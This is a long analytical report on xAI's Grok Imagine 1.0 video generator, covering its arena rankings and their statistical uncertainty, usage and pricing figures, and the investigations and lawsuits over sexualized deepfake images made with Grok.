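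Arena would need about 18,500 votes on that one pair of models to distinguish 50.7% from 50% with the usual 95% confidence. By February 10, Grok had 13,668 image-to-video votes in total, spread across all its competitors.

The confidence intervals confirm this. The table below combines Arena's text-to-video scores from January 27 (Arena, 2026) with the image-to-video scores it published on February 10. The last column gives Arena's range of possible ranks for each model, given the uncertainty in the scores.

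| Model | Score | Votes | Possible places |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Text-to-video, January 27** | | | |
| Veo 3.1 | 1,370 ± 14 | 12,508 | 1–5 |
| Sora 2 Pro | 1,370 ± 11 | 10,814 | 1–5 |
| Grok Imagine | 1,357 ± 12 | 7,147 | 1–7 |
| Sora 2 | 1,339 ± 10 | 13,436 | 4–7 |
| **Image-to-video, February 10** | | | |
| Grok Imagine, 720p | 1,402 ± 9 | 13,668 | 1–4 |
| Veo 3.1, 1080p | 1,401 ± 12 | 8,979 | 1–5 |
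| Veo 3.1 | 1,395 ± 11 | 23,412 | 1–6 |
| Grok Imagine, 480p | 1,380 ± 9 | 19,547 | 3–6 |

Grok ranked fourth in text-to-video, but its true rank could have been anywhere from first to seventh. Scores also changed over time by more than the gaps between the leading models. OpenAI's best model scored 1,356 on January 21, according to LMArena's *Text-to-Video Arena* (2026), and 1,370 six days later. Arena had just started combining votes from its website with votes from its Discord server, so a different group of voters may have caused some of the change.

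Grok's text-to-video score on Arena barely changed as votes accumulated, from 1,358 on March 6, after 33,739 votes, to 1,357 on May 12, after 108,058. Grok had slipped to eighth place by then, but only because Arena had added other models and higher-resolution versions of Veo. The extra votes did not separate Grok from Sora 2 Pro, as their May intervals of 1,357 ± 7 and 1,368 ± 8 still overlapped. The standard Sora 2, at 1,339 ± 7, was now clearly behind Grok.

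Arena still ranked Grok first in image-to-video on March 6, with a score of 1,404 ± 6, two points ahead of Veo 3.1. A month later, ByteDance's new Seedance 2.0 led Grok by 29 points.

### Why the two arenas disagreed

Sora 2 Pro's ranking differed more between the arenas than Grok's did. It placed ninth in text-to-video on Artificial Analysis but close to first on Arena, most likely because of sound.

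Arena's voters favored video with sound. OpenEnvision Lab's *Multimodal Arena* (2026), a copy of the February leaderboards, lists Veo 3 twice in text-to-video, at 1,340 with sound and 1,256 without. With that 84-point lead, the version with sound would be expected to win 62% of the votes between the two. Kling 2.5 Turbo, which made silent clips, was 147 points behind Sora 2 Pro and would be expected to win about 30% of the votes against it.

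Kling 2.5 Turbo seems to have done much better on Artificial Analysis, since *xAI’s Cost-Effective Video Generator* lists it before Veo 3.1 among the models that Grok beat. Kling's video is silent and is unlikely to have ranked so high if voters had heard the other models' soundtracks, so Artificial Analysis probably played all the clips without sound.

By June 2026, Artificial Analysis ranked clips with and without sound separately, as its *Text to Video Leaderboard (With Audio)* shows, and the results support this explanation. Without sound, Grok was fourth, behind three models released after January, so it still ranked above every model it had faced at launch. With sound, it was eleventh, at 1,078 ± 9, while Veo 3.1 was fourth, at 1,094 ± 9. Grok apparently had the better picture and Veo the better combination of picture and sound, though Veo's 16-point lead with sound means it would win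 only 52% of votes against Grok.

Sound does not fully explain why the arenas' rankings differ. Sora 2 Pro was slightly ahead of Grok on Arena but six points behind it on the June leaderboard, even with sound. Several other differences between the arenas may have contributed.

Grok's score depended partly on resolution. Arena ranked its 720p and 480p clips separately in image-to-video, and the 720p version scored 22 points higher, which corresponds to winning 53% of votes between the two. That gap is more than four times Grok's lead over Veo at launch. It is unclear which version the first text-to-video voters saw. According to Arena's log, the 480p version joined that leaderboard on January 28, but the February copy of the leaderboard lists only a 720p version.

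The voters also differed. On Arena's Discord server, people could vote on clips that somebody else had requested, while on the website only the person who wrote the prompt could vote. Someone who asked for a red umbrella will notice that it came out blue, but a stranger may choose the prettier clip. Artificial Analysis has since stopped counting public votes in its rankings. It now uses screened evaluators and discards a whole session if the evaluator fails hidden checks. The June page still described the rankings as based on user votes, so the January results probably came from public voting.

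The arenas also used different prompts. Arena's users write their own, while Artificial Analysis uses a fixed set. It now divides that set evenly among uses such as advertising and animation, and among skills such as physics and camera control. If Grok was better than Veo at cartoons but worse at realistic street scenes, the share of each type of prompt would determine which model ranked higher.

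xAI took the Artificial Analysis rankings from January 28 and the Arena scores from February 4. That week matters more for Grok than for an established model, because Grok had only just started to receive votes.

### What the votes leave out

An arena reduces very different tastes to one number. In *TasteRoute*, an October 2026 study of 30 video generators, viewers compared pools of competing videos. The most successful generator won only 10.1% of the pools, while 28 of the 30 won at least one (*TasteRoute* (2026)). The content of the prompts explained little of the disagreement.

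In 7% of the pools, the preferences were circular. Suppose one viewer ranks three clips A, B, C, a second ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Then two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. No set of scores can represent these preferences, because if A scores above B and B scores above C, A must also score above C.

People often disagree about which of two clips is better. In *MSBench* (2026), which compares longer, multi-shot videos, two viewers agreed 77% of the time, excluding ties. An Elo score averages over these disagreements, so when two models are a few points apart, it is a poor guide to which one a particular user will prefer.

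*Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026), a survey of image generation, points out that arena scores can hide a consistent weakness if few prompts test for it. Gadgetbyte Nepal found that version 1.0 did poorly when objects had to interact. If one prompt in 20 involved such an interaction, and Grok lost all of those votes but won half of the others, its share would fall from 50% to 47.5%, lowering its score by only about 17 points. A user who mostly wanted clips of people juggling or cooking would find the model much worse than its score suggested.

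The choice of prompts also adds uncertainty. *WorldJen* (2026) tested six video models on 50 prompts and recalculated the scores many times with different samples of those prompts. The resulting intervals ranged from ±55 points for a small version of Wan to ±69 for Veo 3.1 Fast, about five times as wide as Arena's. With only 20 prompts, the six models ranked in the same order as with all 50 in just a third of the draws.

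This problem is smaller on Arena, where users write many different prompts and no single prompt has much influence. It matters more for Artificial Analysis, which reuses its prompts. Artificial Analysis acknowledges that its intervals may be slightly too narrow because they treat every vote as independent.

Uneven vote counts are another difficulty. On January 27 Grok had 7,147 text-to-video votes, while one of Google's models had 25,770. Michigan Engineering's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (2025) reports that researchers tested several rating systems on chatbot votes and found that Bradley-Terry could be accurate, but only when the models had similar numbers of comparisons. Arena tries to correct for uneven counts by giving less weight to frequent matchups, which widens the intervals. This may be why Grok's interval shrank only from ±12 to ±7 by May. With 15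 times as many votes, it should otherwise have reached about ±3.

A small lead can also depend on a few votes. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model* (2025) presents a method for finding the votes that most affect a ranking of chatbots, removing them and recalculating the scores. Removing a few votes could easily reverse Grok's lead over Veo in image-to-video. If the two had been compared 1,000 times and Grok had won 507 to 493, removing 15 of its wins would put Veo ahead.

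### Testing before release

Companies can test a model anonymously with Arena's users before releasing it. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that a few companies, including Meta, Google and Amazon, had used this to test several versions of a chatbot and publish only the best score. Some versions score too high by luck, and the highest score is likely to be one of those. In the paper's simulation, testing 10 versions raised the best score by about 100 points.

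Part of that gain comes from finding a version that is really better, or at least better at winning votes. But luck alone would be enough to affect Grok's ranking. If a company tested 10 identical versions and each score had an interval of ±12, the highest score would be about nine points too high on average, which is as large as the gap between Grok and Veo 3.1 in text-to-video.

xAI did test Grok Imagine on Arena before its release. Arena marks the score of such a model as "preliminary" until enough new votes come in, and the copy by OpenEnvision Lab shows this label next to Grok's video scores. There is no evidence that xAI tested many versions and kept the luckiest, and the later votes suggest it did not benefit from luck. A score that was nine points too high in January should have fallen by May, when more than 90% of the votes were new. Grok's stayed the same.

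### xAI's test of video editing

Arena did not rank video editing until March, so xAI presented its own test at launch. The test's videos came from IVEBench, a public benchmark for editing by written instruction. *IVEBench* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) contains 600 videos, each with an editing instruction that a language model wrote and people then checked and improved. The instructions cover eight categories of edits, such as changing the number of objects, the way someone moves or the camera angle.

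IVEBench normally calculates 12 automatic scores in three groups: the quality of the new video, how well it follows the instruction, and how faithfully it preserves everything else. Both instruction following and faithfulness need to be measured because a model that returned the original video unchanged would be perfectly faithful but would ignore the instruction. Among the research models that Chen and colleagues tested, InsV2V scored 0.82 for faithfulness but only 0.39 for following instructions. AnyV2V followed instructions slightly better, at 0.42, but scored 0.59 for faithfulness.

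xAI replaced the automatic scores with human raters, who compared Grok's edit with a competitor's side by side. The table shows how often they preferred Grok:

| | Against Kling O1 | Against Runway Aleph |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Overall | 57.0% | 64.1% |
| Following the instruction | 53.1% | 57.4% |
| Consistency | 60.6% | 63.1% |

The overall results correspond to Elo leads of about 49 and 101 points, much larger than the gaps between the leading video generators on Arena. Grok's main advantage was consistency. Against Runway Aleph, its overall result was better than both of its other results, so the raters must also have liked something else about its clips, perhaps how they looked.

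xAI did not state how many raters it used or how many votes they cast. With one vote on each of the 600 videos, the margin of error would be about four percentage points. Grok's overall lead over Kling O1 would be safe, but its 53.1% for following instructions could be chance.

Videos in IVEBench have up to 1,024 frames, or about 43 seconds at 24 frames a second, but Grok's API could edit at most 8.7 seconds. xAI must have shortened the longest videos or left them out, and either choice would make the test easier than the full benchmark. xAI also chose the models to compare with Grok, and included neither Veo nor Sora.

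Public voting nevertheless supported the result. When Arena introduced its own editing leaderboard in March, Grok ranked first, closely followed by Kling o3 Pro, according to VO3 AI's *2026's Top 2 AI Video Models Revealed*. This is better evidence than xAI's test because xAI did not control the prompts or the voters.

### How long a clip took

xAI also measured latency, the time from sending a request to receiving the finished clip. It gave each model the same 10 prompts, ran each prompt 10 times and asked for eight seconds of video at 720p. A program checked once a second whether the clip was ready. xAI then took the median of the 100 times and plotted it against the models' arena scores.

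A median can hide long waits. If 60 clips took one minute each and another 40 took five minutes each, the median would be one minute, but the average would be 2.6 minutes.

xAI did not reach all the models in the same way. It sent requests for Grok to its own API, for Veo to Google's and for Sora to OpenAI's, but used fal for every other model. An intermediary can add its own queue and transfer time, which may have put models such as Kling at a disadvantage. The comparison with Veo and Sora is fairer, since xAI went directly to the developer in each case.

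Artificial Analysis provided an outside check. *xAI’s Cost-Effective Video Generator* gives these average times from around the launch:

| Model | Seconds per video |
| --- | --- |
| Vidu Q2 | 39.1 |
| Kling 2.5 Turbo | 89.2 |
| Grok Imagine 1.0 | 110.1 |
| MiniMax Hailuo 2.3 | 167.1 |
| Sora 2 Pro | 448.4 |

Grok combined a top ranking with a fairly short wait. It took about a quarter as long as Sora 2 Pro to generate a video, but almost three times as long as Vidu Q2.

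The length of these videos is uncertain. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Video Model Comparisons* gave generation times for five seconds of video at 720p, or the closest settings a model offered. If Artificial Analysis used the same settings in January, Grok's users waited about 22 seconds for each second of video. The times are hard to compare with xAI's, which were for eight-second clips.

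Artificial Analysis now sends a request every two hours over three days and includes queueing time, so its measurements cover busy periods as well as quiet ones. In that respect, its method is closer to what a customer experiences. xAI did not state when it ran its tests. If the 40-odd seconds xAI later gave for a six-second clip was close to the usual time, much of the 110 seconds at launch may have been queueing time.

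## How much it was used, who could use it and what it cost

When xAI launched version 1.0, it reported that Grok Imagine had generated 1.245 billion videos in the previous 30 days, an average of 41.5 million a day. Until then, clips had usually been limited to six seconds.

King of Computer Media's *Major Breakthrough! xAI Unveils Grok Imagine 1.0* (2026) wrongly gives the number as 12 billion in its headline but has the correct figure in the text.

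### What the 1.245 billion covers

The 30 days ran from about January 3 to February 1, ending just before the official release, so version 0.9 probably made most of the videos. Some users could make 10-second clips from January 21, so the new model may have made some of them. The figure is good evidence that people used the earlier product heavily, but we can infer little from it about how they received version 1.0.

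The scandal over Grok's sexualized images took place during the same weeks. xAI reached its total even though X limited free users from January 9. The limit did not apply to the separate Grok app.

Nobody outside xAI can say how many of the videos were sexual, because outsiders could see only the ones that users chose to share. The still pictures that the New York Times counted on X averaged about 490,000 a day at their peak. Grok Imagine made about 85 times as many videos a day over the month. If 1% of the month's videos sexualized a real person without consent, that would be more than 12 million videos.

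xAI also did not define what it counted as a video. Several things could make the total much larger than the number of clips anyone wanted:

- Repeated attempts. Someone who generates 20 versions of a scene and keeps one may add 20 to the count.
- Blocked clips. xAI may have counted finished videos that its filters then withheld.
- Failed attempts. In March, subscribers complained that these used up their quotas, and a system that charges users for failures might include them in its totals too.
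- Casual clips. On X, a user could hold a finger on any picture and turn it into a video, so making one took very little effort or interest.

SpaceX's *S-1/A* (2026), its share prospectus, reports that 89 million people a month used Grok's AI features at the end of December 2025 and 117 million at the end of March 2026. With about 100 million users in January, 1.245 billion videos would average 12 per person. Many of those people presumably only chatted with Grok. If one in ten made videos, they made about 125 each, or four a day.

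Four a day is believable for a free tool that often needs several attempts, so the total doesn't require an implausible number of users. A small group of very active users could also account for much of it.

### Growth after the release

At a staff meeting about two weeks after the launch, a member of the Imagine team said that users were generating "close to 50 million videos every day". The meeting transcript, *Elon Musk Reveals xAI's Insane Supercluster & SpaceX Moon Mission Secrets* (2026), also gives a figure of six billion images in 30 days.

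*Making Life Multiplanetary*, an unofficial summary of SpaceX's share offering, gives a still higher figure of more than two billion videos and about 10 billion images a month. It does not cite a source, but the figure may come from SpaceX's presentations to investors. Most statistics in SpaceX's *Roadshow Presentation* (2026) run to March 31.

The table converts these totals to daily averages, and adds Musk's highest figure from the week of the August launch:

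| Period | Videos a day | Images a day |
| --- | --- | --- |
| August 8, 2025 | – | More than 44 million |
| 30 days before version 1.0 | 41.5 million | – |
| Mid-February 2026 | Close to 50 million | 200 million |
| Probably March 2026 | More than 67 million | About 330 million |

If the last row is right, people were by then making at least 60% more videos a day than in January. Version 1.0 may have contributed, but Grok also gained users over the same months. The increase from January to mid-February is less certain, because "close to 50 million" could describe a few unusually busy days, while the January figure is a monthly average.

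### More than everyone else combined?

xAI staff also claimed that Grok Imagine made more videos than all of its competitors combined. Ethan He wrote this on launch day, naming Sora and Veo. At the staff meeting, Musk extended the claim to images, and the Imagine team added the qualification "to the best of our knowledge".

The claim could be true, since Grok Imagine was free and built into a large social network. King of Computer Media attributed its volume mainly to free access and sexual content. But xAI gave no video totals for any competitor, and a fair comparison would also have to include Chinese generators, such as Kling and Seedance, and the videos developers make through APIs.

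For images, the team compared xAI's six billion with the one billion that Google had recently reported from its Nano Banana model in 30 days. This comparison depends on how many pictures each model makes per prompt. If Grok made 30, as in the August example, six billion pictures would take only 200 million prompts. People would then have used Nano Banana five times as often if it made one picture per prompt.

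### Subscribers and revenue

SpaceX's user numbers are estimates, but they are better evidence than xAI's posts because investors can sue over false statements in a prospectus. SpaceX counts registered users who used the service at least once in 30 days, and tries not to count someone twice for using both Grok and X. Together, Grok and X had about 550 million monthly users in March, and roughly one in five of them used Grok's AI features.

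Few Grok users paid. According to Social Media Today, 4.4 million people subscribed to X Premium or Premium+ and 1.9 million to one of the SuperGrok plans, for a total of 6.3 million. The SuperGrok subscribers equal 1.6% of the people who used Grok in March. Even if every X subscriber also used Grok, only about 5% of users would be paying.

Revenue from subscriptions to Grok and X rose by $365 million in 2025 and by another $177 million in the first quarter of 2026, as *SpaceX Listed Grok’s ‘Spicy’ Mode as a Risk in Its IPO Filing* reports. X subscriptions also include features such as fewer ads, and SuperGrok includes better access to the chatbot, so we can't tell how much of the increase came from people who wanted to make videos.

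The AI segment as a whole, which includes advertising on X, had revenue of $818 million and an operating loss of $2.47 billion in the first quarter. SpaceX told investors that it was still early in turning Grok's users into subscribers and might put advertising into the Grok app.

### Who could use version 1.0

Reports from the launch differ on who could make videos for free. Social Media Today implied that only paying X users could make videos at all. *xAI’s Cost-Effective Video Generator* describes the tool as free for "X Basic and Premium users", with longer videos for Premium. King of Computer Media wrote that free users could make clips of up to six seconds.

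King of Computer Media was most likely right, because users complained about losing their free six-second videos when free access ended in March. Social Media Today may have been thinking of Grok's account on X, which had required a subscription since January. The phrase "X Basic" is confusing because Basic is the cheapest paid plan on X. It may mean that Basic subscribers paid nothing extra, or it may refer to ordinary free accounts.

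The table shows the most likely arrangement in February 2026:

| User | Price | Longest new clip | Quota |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No subscription | Free | 6 seconds | A limited number a day |
| X Basic | – | Probably 6 seconds | – |
| X Premium | $8 a month | 10 seconds | – |
| X Premium+ | – | Probably 10 seconds | Dozens a day |
| SuperGrok | $30 a month | Probably 10 seconds | Dozens a day |
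| Developers (API) | $4.20 a minute of video | 15 seconds | Pay per use |

The SuperGrok price dates from August 2025, and the X Premium price from January. The quotas are the least certain figures because they come from what users remembered in March. One user who wanted the free plan back asked for three to five videos a day, which may be roughly what free accounts had received.

### The end of free access

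*Grok Just Locked Its Best Features Behind a Paywall* (Mussel, 2026) reports that xAI ended free access to image and video generation on March 19, 2026, about six weeks after the launch, without announcing it. Free users who tried to make a picture or a video saw a request to subscribe. xAI also tightened the free limits on text chat.

The change confused users at first. CTech's *New Grok Imagine limits spark user fury* reports that Grok's account on X apologized for a "video quota glitch" and called the reductions temporary. That was wrong, or at least misleading, about free access. A few days later, an xAI employee confirmed that Grok Imagine would be for paying users only "in the near term", according to LatestLY's *xAI Restricts Grok Imagine Image and Video Generation to SuperGrok Subscribers* (2026).

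LatestLY's title suggests that only SuperGrok subscribers kept access. One user posted a screenshot and wrote that X Premium and the plans above it also qualified. If so, Basic subscribers lost access along with free users.

Paying SuperGrok and Premium+ subscribers also reported on Reddit that they could now make only about 10 videos every eight hours, and that xAI had cut some quotas by up to 80%. That is about 30 videos a day, so an 80% cut would mean the old limit was about 150. Other subscribers remembered "dozens per day", which would make the cut much smaller. The limits may have differed between plans, or changed several times.

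LatestLY attributes the paywall to growing demand. ZSky's *Is Grok Imagine Free in 2026?* (2026) instead points to pressure from European and British regulators over deepfakes, and some Reddit users blamed abuse and lawsuits. ZSky sells a competing generator with a free plan, so it has an interest in presenting the change as permanent.

Demand explains the decision better than regulatory pressure does, because xAI cut paying subscribers' quotas at the same time. Reducing a SuperGrok subscriber's limit from 150 videos a day to 30 would help a company short of computing power, but regulators had no obvious reason to want it. Regulatory pressure may still have influenced the decision, since xAI had already presented the January charge for images on X as a way to deter abuse.

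The API price gives an idea of how much xAI was giving away. At $4.20 a minute, a six-second clip costs 42 cents, so 1.245 billion clips, a month's worth, would cost about $523 million. The whole AI segment, including X, took in $818 million in the first quarter. xAI's own costs were surely far below its list price, especially for the lower-resolution clips of version 0.9, and most free users would never have paid 42 cents for a clip. But even if xAI's costs were a tenth of the list price, it would have spent more than $50 million on a month of videos.

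Even after the cuts, subscriptions were still cheaper than the API for heavy users. A SuperGrok subscriber who made 30 ten-second clips a day would get five minutes of video daily, which would cost $21 through the API. Two days of clips at that price would cost more than the monthly subscription fee.

By June, SpaceX listed four Grok plans: basic, SuperGrok Lite, SuperGrok and SuperGrok Heavy, with higher limits on the more expensive ones. The cheapest paid plan, presumably SuperGrok Lite, cost $10 a month in the United States. According to ZSky, free accounts could use a small text model but could not make images or videos.

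### What developers paid

Developers paid for each second of video. *xAI’s Cost-Effective Video Generator* compares the prices at launch, and the other columns follow from them:

| Model | Per minute | Per 10 seconds | 20 attempts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grok Imagine | $4.20 | $0.70 | $14 |
| Kling 2.5 Turbo (no sound) | $4.20 | $0.70 | $14 |
| Veo 3.1 Preview | $12 | $2 | $40 |
| Sora 2 Pro | $30 | $5 | $100 |

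Grok Imagine cost about a third as much as Veo and a seventh as much as Sora 2 Pro. The gap with OpenAI would be smaller if the comparison included the cheaper standard Sora 2. Kling cost the same as Grok, but developers who wanted sound had to add it separately.

The last column matters because many clips are unusable. For example, a hand may pass through a cup, or a speaker's lips may not match the words. If one attempt in 20 succeeds, a usable 10-second clip costs $14 on average with Grok, and a one-minute film made from six such clips would cost $84. The same film would cost $240 with Veo and $600 with Sora 2 Pro.

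Those are averages, so an unlucky developer would pay more. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, the chance that the first 20 all fail is about 36% (0.95²⁰). To be 95% sure of getting at least one usable clip, the developer would have to budget for 59 attempts, which would cost about $41 with Grok, $118 with Veo and $295 with Sora 2 Pro.

A more expensive model can still be cheaper if it succeeds more often:

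cost per usable clip = price per attempt / success rate

If Grok succeeds once in 20 attempts, each success costs $14. To match that, Veo has to succeed once in seven attempts, and Sora 2 Pro slightly more than once in three. The video arenas give little reason to expect such a large difference in success rates on typical prompts, since voters on Arena liked the three models almost equally. The difference is more plausible for tasks at which Grok was weak, such as showing objects that interact. For those tasks, a developer would do better to compare the models on a few of their own prompts than to choose by price.

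The calculation also leaves out the time spent writing prompts and checking clips. If each attempt takes a minute of work by someone who earns $30 an hour, 20 attempts cost another $10. The total is then $24 for Grok and $50 for Veo, so Grok costs about half as much as Veo instead of a third.

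## Investigations and lawsuits over Grok's images, January to December 2026

By the time xAI released version 1.0 on February 2, British and EU regulators and California's attorney general had opened investigations into Grok's sexualized images. Another 35 attorneys general had written to the company, and at least two lawsuits were pending. The next day, Paris prosecutors searched X's offices and Britain's data protection authority opened its own investigations.

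Canada's privacy commissioner is the only one of these authorities known to have found a violation so far. The table shows the main investigations and the latest known step in each:

| Authority | Opened | Law | Largest fine | Latest known step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ofcom (UK) | January 12 | Online Safety Act | £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue | Narrowed in October, still open |
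| California attorney general | January 14 | State law | – | No public update by late November |
| European Commission | January 26 | Digital Services Act | 6% of worldwide revenue | Still open in December |
| Paris prosecutors | Before the scandal | Criminal law | – | Musk missed a hearing on April 20 |
| Information Commissioner (UK) | February 3 | Data protection law | £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide revenue | Formal investigations opened |
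| Data Protection Commission (Ireland) | February | GDPR | €20 million or 4% of worldwide revenue | Investigation opened |
| Privacy Commissioner (Canada) | – | Privacy law | None | Violation found on June 11 |

Where the table gives both an amount and a percentage, the higher of the two applies.

### Ofcom's case against X

Britain's Online Safety Act requires social networks to assess the risk that people will encounter illegal content, and to take proportionate measures against it. Ofcom, the communications regulator, opened an investigation into X after reports that people were using Grok on the site to make and share such content. According to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), the regulator wanted to know whether X had assessed the risks properly, kept intimate image abuse and child abuse material away from users, and removed illegal content quickly. It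 also examined whether children could see pornography on X.

X replied that it had taken measures to stop these edits. On January 15 Ofcom called this a "welcome development" but continued its investigation, according to *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes?*, a summary by the law firm CMS. When Prime Minister Keir Starmer raised the possibility of banning X, Musk accused the British government of looking for "any excuse for censorship".

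Ofcom has to gather evidence, issue a provisional notice setting out its case, and let X respond before it can fine the company. On October 14, nine months after opening the investigation, Ofcom was still gathering evidence. It planned another update before the end of the year.

Ofcom also narrowed the case that day. It had found that, under specific conditions, accounts without a completed age check could see pornography that X was supposed to restrict to adults. The problem was not directly related to the reports about Grok. X fixed it, and Ofcom set aside the child protection part of the case without making a finding. The part about illegal content, including intimate images of adults and sexual images of children, continues.

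The maximum fine, 10% of a year's revenue, would be about $330 million if revenue at SpaceX's AI segment, which includes X, continued at its rate from the first quarter of 2026. Some of that revenue may not count toward the limit. In the most serious cases, Ofcom can also ask a court to order advertisers and payment companies to withdraw from a site, or internet providers to block it.

The investigation covers X but not the separate Grok app. Ofcom has warned that the law limits what it can do about standalone chatbots, according to Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns*. A chatbot falls outside the Act if it does not let users interact with each other, does not search multiple websites, and cannot generate pornography, according to law firm Katten's summary, *Ofcom's Investigations into AI Platforms*. Grok's app clearly could generate pornography, so some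 of the Act's rules may apply to it. But the rules on illegal content that users share with each other mostly concern services like X.

If someone makes a sexual video of a classmate with Grok Imagine and posts it on X, the UK's Online Safety Act treats it like any other user's post. Ofcom's case does not cover the video if the person keeps it in the Grok app or sends it to friends outside X. This is a serious gap, because the most explicit material researchers found came from Grok's app and website.

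### The European Commission and X's risk reports

The European Commission opened its case against X under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to identify, analyze and reduce the risks their services create. The platforms publish a report on the results every year. X had published three, and none assessed Grok as a risk, according to *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026).

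The central legal question is whether X had to include Grok. The Act covers a platform's own service and its related systems. X could argue that Grok is a separate product made by a separate company. Vergnolle examined the legal and technical links between the two and concluded that Grok, which is available in three variants, is either part of X or a related system. That conclusion is convincing for Grok's account on X but less obvious for the standalone app.

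In its reports, X also treated child protection mainly as checking ages and limiting minors' access. In one, it described child abuse material as a "highly adversarial area" but still rated its spread on X as low-risk. Vergnolle contrasts this with the size of Grok's safety team. The Washington Post reported on the day version 1.0 came out that, according to internal documents, the team had two or three people for most of 2025. Grok had about 83.5 million monthly users, or roughly 30 to 40 million per safety employee.

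Vergnolle sees the case as a test of the whole Act, because if the Commission cannot enforce it against child abuse material, which is clearly illegal, it will hardly succeed against disinformation or addictive design. But the case against X may be harder than this suggests. Vergnolle writes that users made at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse, but that number is the Center for Countering Digital Hate's estimate for all sexualized pictures of minors, and not every such picture is illegal everywhere. The clearly criminal images that the Internet Watch Foundation found did not come from Grok's account on X. The Commission may have to rely on X's failure to assess the risk, which it can prove without showing that each picture was illegal.

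A decision could take years. In late 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million in a separate case under the same law, partly because X's blue checkmarks misled users. Cook and Chan (2026), in *EU vows to defend its stand against X*, report that this fine, the first under the Act, followed a two-year investigation. If the Grok case also takes two years, the Commission will decide it in early 2028. X is challenging the fine before the EU's General Court, and in September 2026 the US Justice Department applied to support the challenge.

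### The criminal investigation in Paris

French ministers reported Grok's images to prosecutors on January 2. The Paris prosecutors' office was already investigating X over alleged abuse of its algorithms and fraudulent extraction of data, and it extended the case to sexual deepfakes and Holocaust denial. On February 3, the prosecutors' cybercrime unit and Europol searched X's Paris offices.

The prosecutors summoned Musk and X's former chief executive, Linda Yaccarino, to a hearing on April 20. Musk did not appear. The prosecutors said the absence of those summoned did not prevent them from continuing the investigation.

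Unlike the regulators' cases, the French case could lead to charges against individuals, and it may also cover Musk's motives. Vergnolle cites a March report in Le Monde that prosecutors suspected Musk of encouraging the deepfake controversy to inflate X's value. Musk's own bikini posts and X's record engagement afterwards show only that X benefited from the attention. To prove the suspicion, prosecutors would need evidence of his intent, such as messages or internal documents.

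### Data protection law reaches further

A photo of a recognizable person is personal data, so a company that alters one generally has to comply with data protection law even if nobody publishes the result. This makes data protection law better suited than social network rules to private images and videos. Britain's Information Commissioner is therefore investigating both X and xAI.

Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which opened its investigation in February, named four articles of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. Applied to a woman whose holiday photo a stranger uploads to Grok, they raise the following questions:

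- Article 5 sets general principles, including fairness. Could she reasonably expect this use of her photo?
- Article 6 requires a legal basis. She did not consent, so the company needs another justification.
- Article 25 requires companies to build data protection into a product. Could the system have refused to undress her?
- Article 35 requires a company to assess high risks in advance. Did it do so before offering the editing function?

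The last two questions resemble those in the Commission's case, but they concern the people pictured rather than the platform as a whole. They could apply equally to videos and still images.

Canada's privacy commissioner announced on June 11 that Grok's image generation had violated Canadian privacy law. The finding supports the view that existing privacy law covers such images, but its direct effect is limited because the commissioner cannot fine companies under the federal privacy law for businesses.

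By March 3, Irish police had opened 244 investigations involving images made with Grok, up from 200 in mid-January. About half concerned child sexual abuse material.

### American states turn to consumer law

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, was the first in the United States to announce an investigation. On January 23, a group representing 31 states, three territories and Washington, D.C., wrote to xAI, according to the list of signatories in *Attorney General Schwalb Demands That X Stop Flood of Nonconsensual, Sexually Explicit*, from the Office of the Attorney General for the District of Columbia.

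They asked xAI to make Grok incapable of producing nonconsensual sexual images, remove the existing ones, act against the users responsible, and let X users decide whether Grok may edit their content. The last measure would have prevented many of the January cases without a filter having to check each picture. The North Carolina Department of Justice acknowledged that xAI's measures appeared to have reduced the number of sexualized images, but wanted the company to make sure the measures worked.

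Two of the signatories, Virginia and Oregon, sued on November 23. OPB's *Sexual images from Elon Musk’s AI chatbot harmed consumers* (2026) reports that they brought separate but similar cases under their consumer protection laws against SpaceX, X and other Musk companies. Virginia is seeking $2,500 for each willful violation and an order to stop the violations.

Under consumer law, the states do not have to settle who counts as the creator of a picture if they can show that the companies misled people about their safeguards. Virginia argues that X made false or misleading statements in January about preventing edits that put real people in revealing clothes, because users could still make such images in the app and on the website.

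The later CBS News test is better evidence for Virginia, because X's announcement of January 14 covered only Grok on X and the test found that such edits still worked there. Virginia also cites xAI's instructions that Grok should "assume good intent" and that words such as "girl" do not necessarily refer to a minor. These show how permissive the system was, but they do not prove that the company misled anyone.

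The amount at stake depends on what the court counts as a violation. If it counted 10,000 violations, Virginia could receive $25 million. If it counted one for each of a million misled users, the total would be $2.5 billion, about three times the quarterly revenue of SpaceX's AI segment.

The company responded that child sexual abuse material, "whether real or AI-generated, is abhorrent", that explicit images made without consent have no place on X or in Grok, and that people who try to create such material should face prosecution (Barmann, 2026, *Two States File Lawsuits Against X and SpaceX Over Sexualized Images*). The response repeats Musk's position from January and does not address the claim that the companies misrepresented their safeguards. Barmann also notes that California had given no update on its investigation since opening it.

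### Baltimore's complaint

Baltimore had used the same approach eight months earlier. It filed its complaint, *Mayor and City Council of Baltimore v. X Corp* (2026), on March 24 under the city's consumer protection ordinance. The city seeks civil penalties, restitution, an order to stop the alleged violations, and the companies' profits from them.

Baltimore's first claim is deception, because X advertised "zero tolerance" for child sexual exploitation and banned nonconsensual intimate images while Grok's own account posted such material. Its second claim is unfairness, which does not depend on any false statement. The city argues that people cannot reasonably avoid the harm because Grok can alter their pictures without their knowledge or participation.

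Some of the evidence is weaker than the city implies in its complaint. To show that the companies promised to prevent deepfakes, the city quotes what it calls their marketing for the "spicy" setting, but the quotes come from a website that is not on xAI's usual domains and may belong to someone else. X's own rules are better evidence for the deception claim because X undoubtedly published them. The city also estimates that 175,000 to 180,000 residents had X accounts and concludes that they were "directly exposed" to Grok's content or to the risk of having their pictures altered. Having an account does not mean that someone saw the images.

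### The people in the pictures

Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children, filed the first prominent private lawsuit against xAI on January 15 in the New York Supreme Court, a trial court. She said Grok users had made fake sexualized images from her photos, including one of her as a child.

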